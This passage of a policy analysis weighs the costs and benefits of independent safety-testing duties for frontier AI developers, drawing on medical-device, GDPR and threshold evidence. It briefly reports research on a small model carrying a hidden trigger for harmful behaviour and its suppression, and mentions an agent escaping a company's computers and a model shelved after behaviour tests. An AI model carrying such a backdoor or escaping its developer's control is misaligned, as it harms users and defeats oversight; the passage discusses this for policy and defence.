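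Stern estimated that the extra wait costs about $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*. Small private companies made 14% of the follow-on devices but 7% of the new ones. This is consistent with delay deterring companies short of money, though small companies may avoid new categories for other reasons.

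Technical novelty explained little of the delay in approval. Fierce Biotech quotes Stern as saying that many of the long delays affected devices that used technology the FDA already knew but belonged to new regulatory categories. Approval became meaningfully faster once the agency had published objective guidelines. The delays seem to have occurred because neither the FDA nor the applicants knew what evidence would be enough.

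LLM developers could easily face the same problem. For example, the first model that can run a chemistry laboratory on its own might reach evaluators before anyone has agreed how to test that ability. If the 34% difference held under the example duty, such a model would wait 20 days instead of 15. The difference could be larger, because new capabilities appear faster than new categories of heart valve, or smaller, because no regulator has to approve the result.

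Stern's dollar figures for medical devices do not apply to language models, because developers replace their models every few months. A device may sell for many years, so a seven-month delay takes up a modest part of its commercial life, but a delay of even a few weeks can take up a significant part of a model's.

### Late releases in Europe

The most direct evidence on AI products comes from companies that launched them later in Europe than elsewhere, or not at all. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but waited until July to launch it in the EU, after Ireland's data protection regulator said the company had not provided enough information about privacy. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in the EU because of the bloc's competition rules for large platforms. European iPhone users got the features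 about five months after Americans did. Also in 2024, Meta withheld from the EU Llama models that could process images and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with European regulators was over using personal data for training.

None of these companies blamed a duty to test for severe risks, and all three decisions came before August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The decisions are good evidence that European law can delay AI products by months, but weak evidence about the effect of safety duties. Apple and Meta were also contesting the rules they blamed, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the rules' effect.

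Europeans lost less than the length of these delays suggests. Most people who could not use Bard in the spring of 2023 could use ChatGPT, so they lost only whatever advantage Bard would have given them over ChatGPT.

Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour prompted OpenAI to shelve the model, so this case is closer to what the example duty might cause. Customers waited roughly a month longer for an improvement, about twice the delay assumed here.

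### Why a six-week delay may buy only a few days

Delay can also be the purpose of a measure, if it gives society more time before dangerous capabilities arrive. But a delay that customers notice may barely change when those capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of the effects of measures Anthropic announced in November 2026. The group's model implies that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

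Six weeks is how much later one training run starts, while two to three days is how much later AI first becomes capable enough to be dangerous. The second delay is shorter because it also depends on research that continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can still test new training methods, improve existing models and write better software. The run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned, so the resulting model may be better than the one they would have started training in November.

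Restricting the research itself has a much larger effect in the group's model. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If this continued throughout the period in which AI comes to speed up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay full research automation by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five months.

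These estimates are medians of wide distributions. The longer ones also assume that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The group wants a far longer slowdown, so it has some reason to regard six weeks as too little. Still, postponing one run by six weeks seems unlikely to postpone all progress by six weeks while research continues.

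The same measure can therefore have a large cost and a small benefit. If Anthropic's next release slipped by the full six weeks, the loss would be $375 million at the assumed $250 million a month, and the benefit would be a few extra days of preparation. Improvements in security and alignment during those weeks could be worth much more, but they are a separate benefit.

The example duty has the same limitation. It delays public release but lets a developer use the new model internally, including for research. Because the duty gains almost no time, its benefit has to come from the faults evaluators find. Legislators who want to gain time would do better to restrict developers' internal use of new models.

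### Projects that never start

A company starts a project when it expects the revenue to exceed the cost, so a duty that adds to the cost eliminates the projects with the lowest expected profit. The public loses only minor products if companies can predict success perfectly; otherwise, some of the abandoned projects would have become very popular.

#### Apps after the EU's data protection law

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricted what app developers could do with personal data and imposed new administrative work on them.

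About a third of the apps disappeared around that time, but they had accounted for only about 3% of usage. The 47% fall in new apps was more important. The groups of apps launched after the law attracted 45% less use, relative to the size of the market, than earlier groups. Since usage fell almost as much as entry, the missing apps would apparently have been about as popular as those that did launch. Janßen and colleagues use a model of how readily people substitute one app for another to estimate that, in the long run, consumers will lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

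The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. GDPR applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, so developers everywhere had to respond. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, while the share in six countries outside the EU ranged from 38% to 50%. This pattern could result from the law's worldwide effects or from something unrelated to the law.

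A response from the University of Oxford (2022) offers an alternative explanation. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also getting better at detecting copies and other low-quality apps. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared from its store on one day in March 2018, nearly two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost far less than a third of its apps.

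This objection is strong against the figure for disappearing apps but weaker against the figure for new ones. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. GDPR therefore probably prevented some useful apps, though the loss may be well below 32%.

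The point about unpredictability also applies to LLMs, because researchers often cannot tell which ideas will work until they try them. However, the size of GDPR's effect on apps is not a good estimate of the example duty's effect on LLMs. Many apps earn so little that a few days of legal work can make them unprofitable, and GDPR also reduced advertising revenue. The example duty would cover eight companies with very large budgets and would not restrict how they make money. GDPR would be a closer comparison for a duty that covered thousands of small companies building products on existing models.

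#### French firms near a size threshold

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, measures how regulation affects patenting by using a threshold in French law. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and accept other duties. The data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2021).

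Firms just below the threshold of 50 employees were less likely to innovate. These firms might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so Aghion and colleagues also studied how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms normally patent more when this happens, but those just below the threshold increased their patenting much less. They appear to have avoided growth that would have brought them under the rules.

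To estimate the effect on the whole economy, the economists fitted a model of growth to these patterns. They estimated that the rules had the same effect as a 2.6% tax on profit and reduced total innovation by 5.7%, which lowered annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The evidence for the response near the threshold is solid, but the national figure depends more on the model. The loss was confined to incremental patents. Firms that crossed the threshold had reason to aim for an advance large enough to justify the extra burden.

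AI laws also have thresholds. The state laws' heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, where a duty that cost $25 million would take 5% of revenue. That could make a developer hesitate to cross the threshold, but probably not for long if its revenue is doubling every year. A compute threshold is easier to avoid. A company that planned to train a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations could reduce the training run to stay below that threshold and lose little performance.

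The French result for incremental patents suggests a different risk for the example duty, which applies to each major new model. A developer might combine several modest improvements into one release to avoid paying for several evaluations. Customers would then wait longer for each improvement, and a regulator could not see the delay. Drafters could reduce this problem by requiring only a short retest after small changes. An appraisal of AI law should not use the 5.7% figure itself, because labour rules raise the cost of employing people, while a testing duty raises the cost of releasing a model.

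#### Medical devices moved to lighter review

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happens when a regulator relaxes its requirements. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence and formal approval, at an average cost of $75 million according to a survey of mostly young companies. The average for Class II is $24 million. Manufacturers of most Class I devices only have to register their facilities.

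Rogers compared device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not moved, before and after each change. In the 12 types that went from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative, patents and new device submissions rose by between 140% and 337%, depending on the comparison group. The number of companies entering for the first time rose by 600%, though from a base of one company per device type every ten years.

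Moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation. Patenting rose by 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Prices of outpatient procedures that used these devices fell by 32%, and serious adverse events also fell. After moves from Class III to Class II, serious adverse events rose slightly. That rise could be due to chance, but with only 12 device types, the study could also have missed a real increase.

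One explanation for the improvement in safety is legal liability. Compliance with the Class II requirements had given manufacturers a defence in court, and once they lost it, they had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was concentrated among large companies that could not escape a judgment through bankruptcy. Removing an AI safety duty would probably not have this effect, because the state laws preserve existing rights to sue and developers would not lose a comparable defence.

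The results also concern established devices such as soft contact lenses, whose faults doctors and engineers already understood. Rogers warns that lighter review can raise risk while people are still discovering how a technology fails. Frontier models are at that stage. The results still support reviewing the duty regularly and relaxing it for well-understood cases, such as a small update to a model that has run for a year without serious incidents.

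#### Lost time on the market

Delay can discourage new projects by shortening the time in which a product earns money. The patent term for a medical device starts when the company files for the patent, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell the device under protection. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of research on EU device rules, reports that until 2026 the evidence that slow assessments reduced innovation came largely from companies' own statements. An economic model in one of the newer studies predicts that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%.

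LLM developers depend more on being ahead of their rivals than on patents. If a model stays ahead for six months, a half-month delay would take up about 8% of that time. But the example duty would delay rivals too, so the developer's lead would shrink only if a competitor not covered by the law caught up or if the developer's evaluations took longer than its rivals' evaluations.

### Research redirected towards safety

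Rojas reports that the more than 100 employees Anthropic moved to safety projects had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models for users). Anthropic moved them voluntarily, but a strict duty could also shift staff to safety work if a developer had to fix serious faults before release.

A researcher's pay is a rough guide to what the company expected the work to be worth. If a company moves 100 researchers from capability to safety work, and each costs an assumed $1 million a year, it gives up about $100 million of capability research a year but gains safety research. The net loss is therefore smaller, and there could be a net gain if the company had been spending too little on safety. An appraiser who has already included these salaries in the cost of fixing faults would count them twice by including them here.

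The two kinds of research also overlap. Researchers developed the method of training models on human ratings of their answers partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it made chatbots far more useful. A duty that leads to more reliable agents might likewise speed up their adoption.

However, more regulation does not always lead to more safety research, especially if compliance protects a company from lawsuits. There are few experts in AI safety, and a developer under pressure to satisfy evaluators may move them from exploratory research to preparing documents. Rogers found that medical device patents mentioned safety more often after the FDA had dropped its Class II requirements.

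### Can a duty increase innovation?

Some people reject the assumption that safety duties must slow innovation. *Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry*, a commentary, cites environmental rules in the United States and drug regulation in Britain as cases in which regulation helped companies innovate or compete. It acknowledges that the relationship is complex and that direct causes are hard to detect. The effect of a rule depends on which problem it solves. For example, Aghion and colleagues cite research in which stronger protection against dismissal increased innovation in US states, possibly because employees were more willing to put effort into new ideas when their employer could not easily fire them.

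Clearer rules are the best-supported route. Published guidelines shortened approval times in Stern's study, and they could do the same for LLMs. If guidelines cut the wait under the example duty from half a month to a quarter of a month, they would save $1 billion a year on the assumptions above. But the guidelines in the study sped up an existing review, so the finding does not imply that an industry with a review and good guidelines innovates more than one with no review. Such an industry could innovate more if customers or investors had been holding back because they did not know what the law would require, but the device evidence does not test this.

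A duty might also increase trust. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices help a company recruit, and that competitors copy them once candidates say why they chose Anthropic. He says customers sometimes have a similar influence. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the six-week delay. One morning's trading in a newly listed and volatile stock is very weak evidence of how investors view delays, and Amodei is describing his own company's strategy. The advantage he describes also comes from being more careful than rivals, and meeting a standard that binds them all would not make a company more careful than they are. A common duty could still help if distrust of AI in general were keeping customers away.

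The most specific proposal is in *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025). It would require every developer that releases a frontier model to publish a small version within one to three months. The small model would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters and be trained on the same data and on the large model's outputs. Outside researchers could then study it in detail and develop safety methods that the developer could apply to the original.

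They cite evidence that such methods can transfer between models. In one experiment, researchers took a small model with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour and found a change to its internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. They then translated that change for use in larger models, where the trigger went from working nearly every time to working less than 5% of the time. In the transfer experiments that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, the models that received such changes had at most eight billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the approach works in frontier models.

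The proposal would be cheap. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that it costs about $93,000 to train, adjust and host an eight-billion-parameter model. At 24 releases a year, the total would be $2.2 million, or about 1% of the assumed cost of complying with the example duty. The estimate leaves out the risk that a small model inherits dangerous knowledge from a large one. The proposal requires a security evaluation before publication, but if the evaluation misses a danger, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing the small model might also help competitors copy the original, which would spread innovation faster but reduce the reward for producing it.

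## Estimating effects on concentration and on developers outside the law

A testing duty costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, because the cost depends on the model and hardly at all on the number of customers. The example duty is assumed to cost $25 million a year, which is 5% of revenue for a developer at SB 53's $500 million threshold but about 0.04% for one with revenue of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic had that much revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026).

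If the smaller developer keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, the duty costs it a quarter of that profit. A developer that makes no profit would have to raise the money from investors.

A legislature could spread the cost by paying evaluators from a levy on developers' revenue. If the eight developers together earn $200 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise the $200 million assumed for the duty. The developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000, and the largest would pay $68 million. Each company would still bear its internal costs, such as engineers' time, and the largest developers would object to paying for their rivals' tests.

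### Do duties entrench the largest developers?

Some critics say the largest developers want safety rules because the rules keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

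Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the technology company Palantir, warned in September 2026 that the rules OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking could produce an oligopoly with control over policy (Brock 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*). Sacks and Lonsdale both come from venture capital, which gives them a reason to prefer light rules for start-ups, though Lonsdale also owns a small stake in Anthropic. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker 2026) points to a different motive among American developers, who are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial lead.

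These motives may be real, but a duty can keep competitors out only if it noticeably raises the cost of entry and applies to the companies trying to enter.

Training a frontier model already costs so much that the example duty's assumed cost of $25 million a year adds little. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the hardware for training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. The final training run used up only about $40 million in energy and hardware value, but a new entrant would still have to buy or rent the hardware. The cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that trend continued, it would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027, and $25 million is 2.5% of that.

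A company that only wants to match last year's models needs much less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If the cost of training fell equally fast, the company could match a $1 billion model a year later for about $333 million at the slow rate or $17 million at the fast one. At the fast rate, complying with the duty would cost more than training the model.

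But most followers would not owe the duty. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. The entrenchment claim is therefore weak for start-ups, which critics mention most, and stronger for a mid-sized developer about to pass $500 million in revenue. It would also become stronger if legislators lowered a compute threshold to keep up with cheaper training. A lower threshold would cover more dangerous models, but it would do more harm to competition because the duty would reach companies for which $25 million is a lot of money.

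The law may still affect exempt start-ups. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors fear customers and investors will come to expect similar paperwork from every AI company, while others see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow.

### Web vendors after the EU's data protection law

The GDPR provides the most detailed evidence on how a new legal duty can change market shares. Websites use outside vendors to place advertisements, host videos and count visitors. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded the vendors that a visitor in France would encounter on more than 27,000 popular sites throughout 2018.

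One week after the law took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook accounting for much of the increase. For comparison, the usual index of concentration, which is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares, rises by 14% when one of eight equal companies closes and the others share its customers equally.

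The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018. Among advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinised most, concentration first rose by 25% and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. Regulators issued few fines that year, and sites had been adding vendors for a decade, so weak enforcement or ordinary growth could explain the recovery, rather than adjustment to the law. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group and put more trust in the one-week figures.

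Other evidence is mixed. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found almost no change in concentration among companies that track users of mobile apps. Between 2017 and 2020, its concentration index rose from 0.112 to 0.115, but fell from 0.071 to 0.067 with apps weighted by installations. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes research in which large technology companies gained market share in advertising and analytics while smaller companies found it harder to compete.

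The GDPR also created new business. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) examined the software that asks visitors for permission to use their data. Fewer than 20 such products were active before the GDPR, compared with 35 by the end of 2019. The early leader, Iubenda, had more than 40% of the market in the sample but quickly lost share to newcomers. A testing duty could similarly attract new evaluation companies even if it burdened some developers.

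These percentages, like the figures for apps, do not transfer to LLMs, but one possible cause of them does. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have favoured large vendors because those vendors offered better compliance and so less legal risk. A hospital choosing a model might likewise prefer a developer with an independent evaluation, which a developer below the threshold would not have. Legislators could reduce this disadvantage by letting smaller developers volunteer for the same evaluation at a subsidised price.

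### Regulatory capture

The Alpena News opinion column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) describes capture as a company taking control of the officials who enforce a law it cannot repeal. Its example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. The board could protect existing airlines because a new one needed its permission to fly. A regulator that licenses AI models would have similar power, so the MONITOR Act's licence is more exposed to this kind of capture than the example duty, which lets no official block a release.

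Companies can also use their influence to keep a law weak. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, criticises Anthropic for offering federal lawmakers its own draft bill. According to Politico, which Merchant quotes, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Officials could rarely prove that a disaster was imminent, so the bill would leave most decisions to developers and do little to keep out rivals.

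In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large developers' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". That law may prohibit rivals from agreeing to slow down, with good reason, because such an agreement could also protect their prices. A duty set by a legislature makes an exemption less necessary because the companies do not have to agree on anything.

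Supporters of the current laws reply that the largest developers bear the burden, which is true of SB 53 because its civil penalties apply only to them. But a company can pay for a duty and still gain from it if its rivals pay more. In the low-case baseline, for example, the duty costs two of the eight developers nothing extra and each of the other six an assumed $25 million. Anthropic was in a similar position to those two when it endorsed SB 53, which largely matched its existing practice. The advantage is trivial against a competitor with tens of billions in revenue but could matter against one near the $500 million threshold.

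### Where to draw the line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that led to SB 53, recommends choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose. A legislature might use revenue or staff numbers to protect start-ups, or test results to prevent misuse. The report warns against relying on compute alone, and against relying on a company's size, since a fairly small developer such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model.

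| Threshold | When a developer knows | How to stay below it | How it becomes outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Learn from another model's outputs, or run the model for longer | Each capability needs less training every year |
| Spending | Roughly, before training | Leave earlier models and data out of the accounts | Prices and efficiency change |
| Revenue | At the end of the year | Postpone sales or restructure the company | Inflation and growth bring in less capable developers |
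| Capability | After training | Test without much effort | Models outgrow the tests |

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training computation a developer could avoid. Reusing an existing model, for instance by training a new one on its outputs, can reduce it by up to about a factor of ten. Letting the finished model use 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation on each question usually saves a factor of about 100 in training, so a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26. This second method is an expensive way to avoid a law, since the developer pays for the extra computation every time someone uses the model.

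*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold, a revoked US order and a British code of practice all leave out computation after training. The three state laws also leave it out, although they do count fine-tuning, which closes one gap that Pistillo and Villalobos identified in the US order.

A fixed compute threshold also weakens with time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in about two years a model trained with 10^25 operations will match one trained with 10^26 today. If it falls sixtyfold a year, this will take about seven months. California's proposed AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, would offset between about seven months and two years of progress.

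DeepSeek's V3 model became famous for its $6 million training budget. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that this figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that V3 had partly learned from. They would count everything a developer spends to produce the final model, except on work that only reduces risks to society. Without that exception, a developer could cross a spending threshold by doing more safety testing.

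They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the duty. A developer can lower its compute by paying more for data written by people, which uses no computation, or lower its cost by using machine-generated data, which uses a lot. SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a developer could have avoided it by staying below either threshold.

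SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue could train the world's most capable model and owe only the lighter duties. This is a serious gap in a law about severe risks, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue.

Capability test results are the closest measure of a model's danger, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the duty to test applies. A sensible compromise is to use compute to decide which models need a short screening test, and the results of that test to decide which need a full evaluation. Ansari also regards compute thresholds as a useful first screen.

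#### Just above the line

A sharp threshold can make growth unprofitable. Under a revenue threshold of $500 million, a developer with a 20% profit margin earns $100 million just below the threshold and $75 million just above it, after paying $25 million for the example duty. Its profit returns to $100 million only when its revenue reaches $625 million. A company whose revenue doubles every year crosses that range in about four months, but one growing 10% a year needs more than two years and has good reason to stay below the threshold.

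A gradual threshold avoids this problem. The developer could pay 5% of its revenue above $500 million towards the evaluation, with public money covering the rest, until its revenue reaches $1 billion and it pays the full $25 million. Each additional dollar of revenue would then cost it five cents, much less than the 20 cents of profit it earns on that dollar.

A compute threshold is harder to phase in because a developer can choose the exact size of a training run. Legislators could let the regulator apply the duties to a model slightly below the threshold if its abilities match those of models above it.

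### How a weak duty can lower safety

A company that adapts a general model for a particular use, such as medical screening, is often much smaller than the model's developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety requirement that applies only to such companies can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, the developer first brings the technology to a safety level d, and the adapter then raises it to a final level s. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals s. If the two companies split it equally, their profits are

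developer's profit = s/2 − d²

adapter's profit = s/2 − (s − d)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as a company does more of it. The table gives the outcomes with and without legal minimums.

| Legal minimum | Developer's level (d) | Final level (s) | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
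| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a legal minimum, the developer and the adapter each contribute 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.5. If the adapter must reach 0.49, the developer can stop its own safety work, because the adapter will do all of it rather than leave the market. Final safety falls slightly, and the adapter loses nearly all of its profit. A weaker requirement of 0.4 reduces safety further, to 0.4, because the developer still does nothing. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue from the less safe product, so it returns to contributing 0.25 and the requirement has no effect. A requirement of 0.5 or more cannot lower safety, because it is at least as high as the level reached without regulation.

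Legal safety minimums for both companies can double safety and raise both companies' profits. Each company would benefit if both did more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a law. This is an innocent explanation for why some companies support regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak requirement on the adapter alone lowers safety. They also simulate a version with three adapters in which companies choose both safety and performance. In one example, regulating only the adapters lowers safety in two of the three markets, but adding a minimum for the developer prevents this.

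The model is theoretical and assumes that customers pay for safety, the law works perfectly, and an adapter can do whatever safety work the developer leaves undone. The last assumption is doubtful for severe risks. A small medical software company could hardly remove a general-purpose language model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, so leaving safety to adapters could have worse results than in the theoretical model. The example duty avoids leaving such work to adapters because it applies to developers of the original models. A law that regulated only the uses of AI would risk leaving it to them, and would also shift profit from small companies to large ones.

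### Open-weight and foreign models

A safety duty that covers only some developers can shift users and risk to developers outside the law. Open-weight models make this easy because anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer cannot recall or switch off downloaded copies.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", calculates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The gap may be longer for some dangerous abilities. Epoch AI (October 2026), in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber", puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

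If a duty stops a closed model from helping an attacker, the attacker may therefore be able to wait a few months and get similar help from an open-weight model. For this kind of misuse, a duty that does not cover open-weight models mostly delays attackers. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair software or prepare vaccines, and they can learn what to expect from evaluations of the closed model. Displacement matters less for accidents inside a developer's own systems, because the existence of a Chinese model does not make an agent that escapes from an American company's computers any less dangerous.

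The earlier step-by-step example assumed that covered models account for 80% of the risk. If that share fell to 30%, the duty would lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.019 percentage points instead of 0.05. That is just under the 0.02 points needed to justify the assumed compliance cost. On these figures, some displacement is tolerable, but a duty that covers less than about a third of the risk is not worth even its direct cost.

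A duty itself could also cause some of the displacement. If it delays each release by half a month and rivals outside the law do not slow down, a three-month lead over them shrinks by a sixth. Few customers would switch for that reason alone, but a six-month licensing review would put the best open-weight models ahead of anything the covered developers could sell.

Critics predict both that safety laws will shut Chinese open-weight models out of the market and that the laws will help those models dominate it. The outcome depends on whether the law covers the companies that host and sell access to the models. A government can require cloud providers to check who their customers are and which models those customers run. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible controls on the use of trained models already exist in some commercial form. But none of the 20 works well against a capable state, and anyone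 with the weights can remove safeguards built into the model. Cloud controls also don't affect models that people run on their own machines.

An evaluation before release is worth more for open-weight developers that the law covers than for other developers, because it is the last chance to stop a dangerous model. But they would find the example duty harder to afford if they give the model away and earn little from it.

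### Relocation and conflicting rules

A developer has little reason to move away from a duty that applies wherever it sells. New York's law covers models that developers deploy or operate in the state, so a developer that moved its office to Texas would still be covered if it kept offering its models in New York. A limit on research computing, such as the one in California's SB 27, gives a much stronger reason to move, because it could apply mainly to work done in the state. A large developer would not relocate to avoid a cost of $25 million a year, but it might relocate to avoid a cap on its research.

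Several laws can cost developers more than one strict law. Where state rules differ only in degree, a developer can follow the strictest. For example, reporting every incident within 72 hours also satisfies California's 15-day limit. Costs rise more when each state requires its own evaluator. If three states each required a separate $25 million evaluation every year, a developer would pay $75 million a year for largely overlapping results. That is 15% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, so a patchwork of state laws could itself reduce competition.

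Large developers want Congress to preempt state laws. Brookings reports that OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53 but stressed the need for federal preemption. The argument for one national rule is strong if the rule contains a real duty. If Congress instead replaced state duties with a voluntary programme, as in the draft Great American AI Act, the argument would be weak because the saving would come from dropping the protection. A single federal law would also end the states' experiments with different designs, such as Illinois's audit, before anyone knew which worked.

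States can reduce duplication without Congress by accepting each other's evaluations. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with comparable federal standards, according to Brookings.

### When one jurisdiction changes global practice

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) notes that the GDPR often becomes a worldwide standard because multinational companies prefer to apply the same protections everywhere. An AI safety duty could also become one, but only under certain conditions.

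A developer will comply only if the market is worth more to it than the cost of compliance. If a jurisdiction provides 5% of a company's sales, a developer earning $68 billion a year has $3.4 billion at stake there and will comply with a duty that costs $25 million. A developer earning $500 million has only $25 million at stake and may leave. A strict duty in a small market can therefore reduce competition there even if it changes nothing elsewhere. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman argue in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that Britain has less scope to set standards alone because it lacks both the EU's power to shape markets and America's direct influence over the industry.

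The regulator also needs penalties large enough to influence developers. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more vendors than those with a large share, and suspect this was because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine also depends on worldwide revenue, so it could have a similar effect, though a company with few European customers may leave Europe instead.

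Finally, following the rule in one place must make it cheaper to follow it everywhere. Evaluations fit this condition well, because a developer that fixes a fault for California is unlikely to keep a faulty version for Ohio. But a company can release a model in other countries during a waiting period, as Google did with Bard, so waiting periods fit the condition badly. A developer could do the same under the example duty if the law applied only to releases within one jurisdiction. Customers elsewhere would then be the first to use the model, before the independent evaluators had finished evaluating it.

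## Specifying what a safety evaluation must demonstrate

The example duty requires an independent evaluation of each major new model but does not yet specify what the evaluation must show. An evaluator could comply by spending a month trying to get the model's help with a biological weapon, or by testing only its arithmetic. A law that requires testing without specifying the claim to be tested can cost the full $25 million assumed for each developer without preventing any harm.

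The modern US system of drug approval grew out of a similar failure. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models before release. Massengill's tests may have been accurate, but they did not show that the drug was safe. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

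### Five claims about safety

A developer that calls a model safe may be making any of five claims. Each needs different evidence and can fail in different ways.

#### The model lacks a dangerous capability

If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, it does not matter whether its safeguards against that use hold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, describes three ways to support this claim:

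- A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. It is cheap, but it cannot clear a model that is more capable than any before it.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for skills that experts think an attacker lacks. If novices usually fail at laboratory work, for example, evaluators test whether the model can guide them through it. The result is only as good as the experts' list of obstacles.
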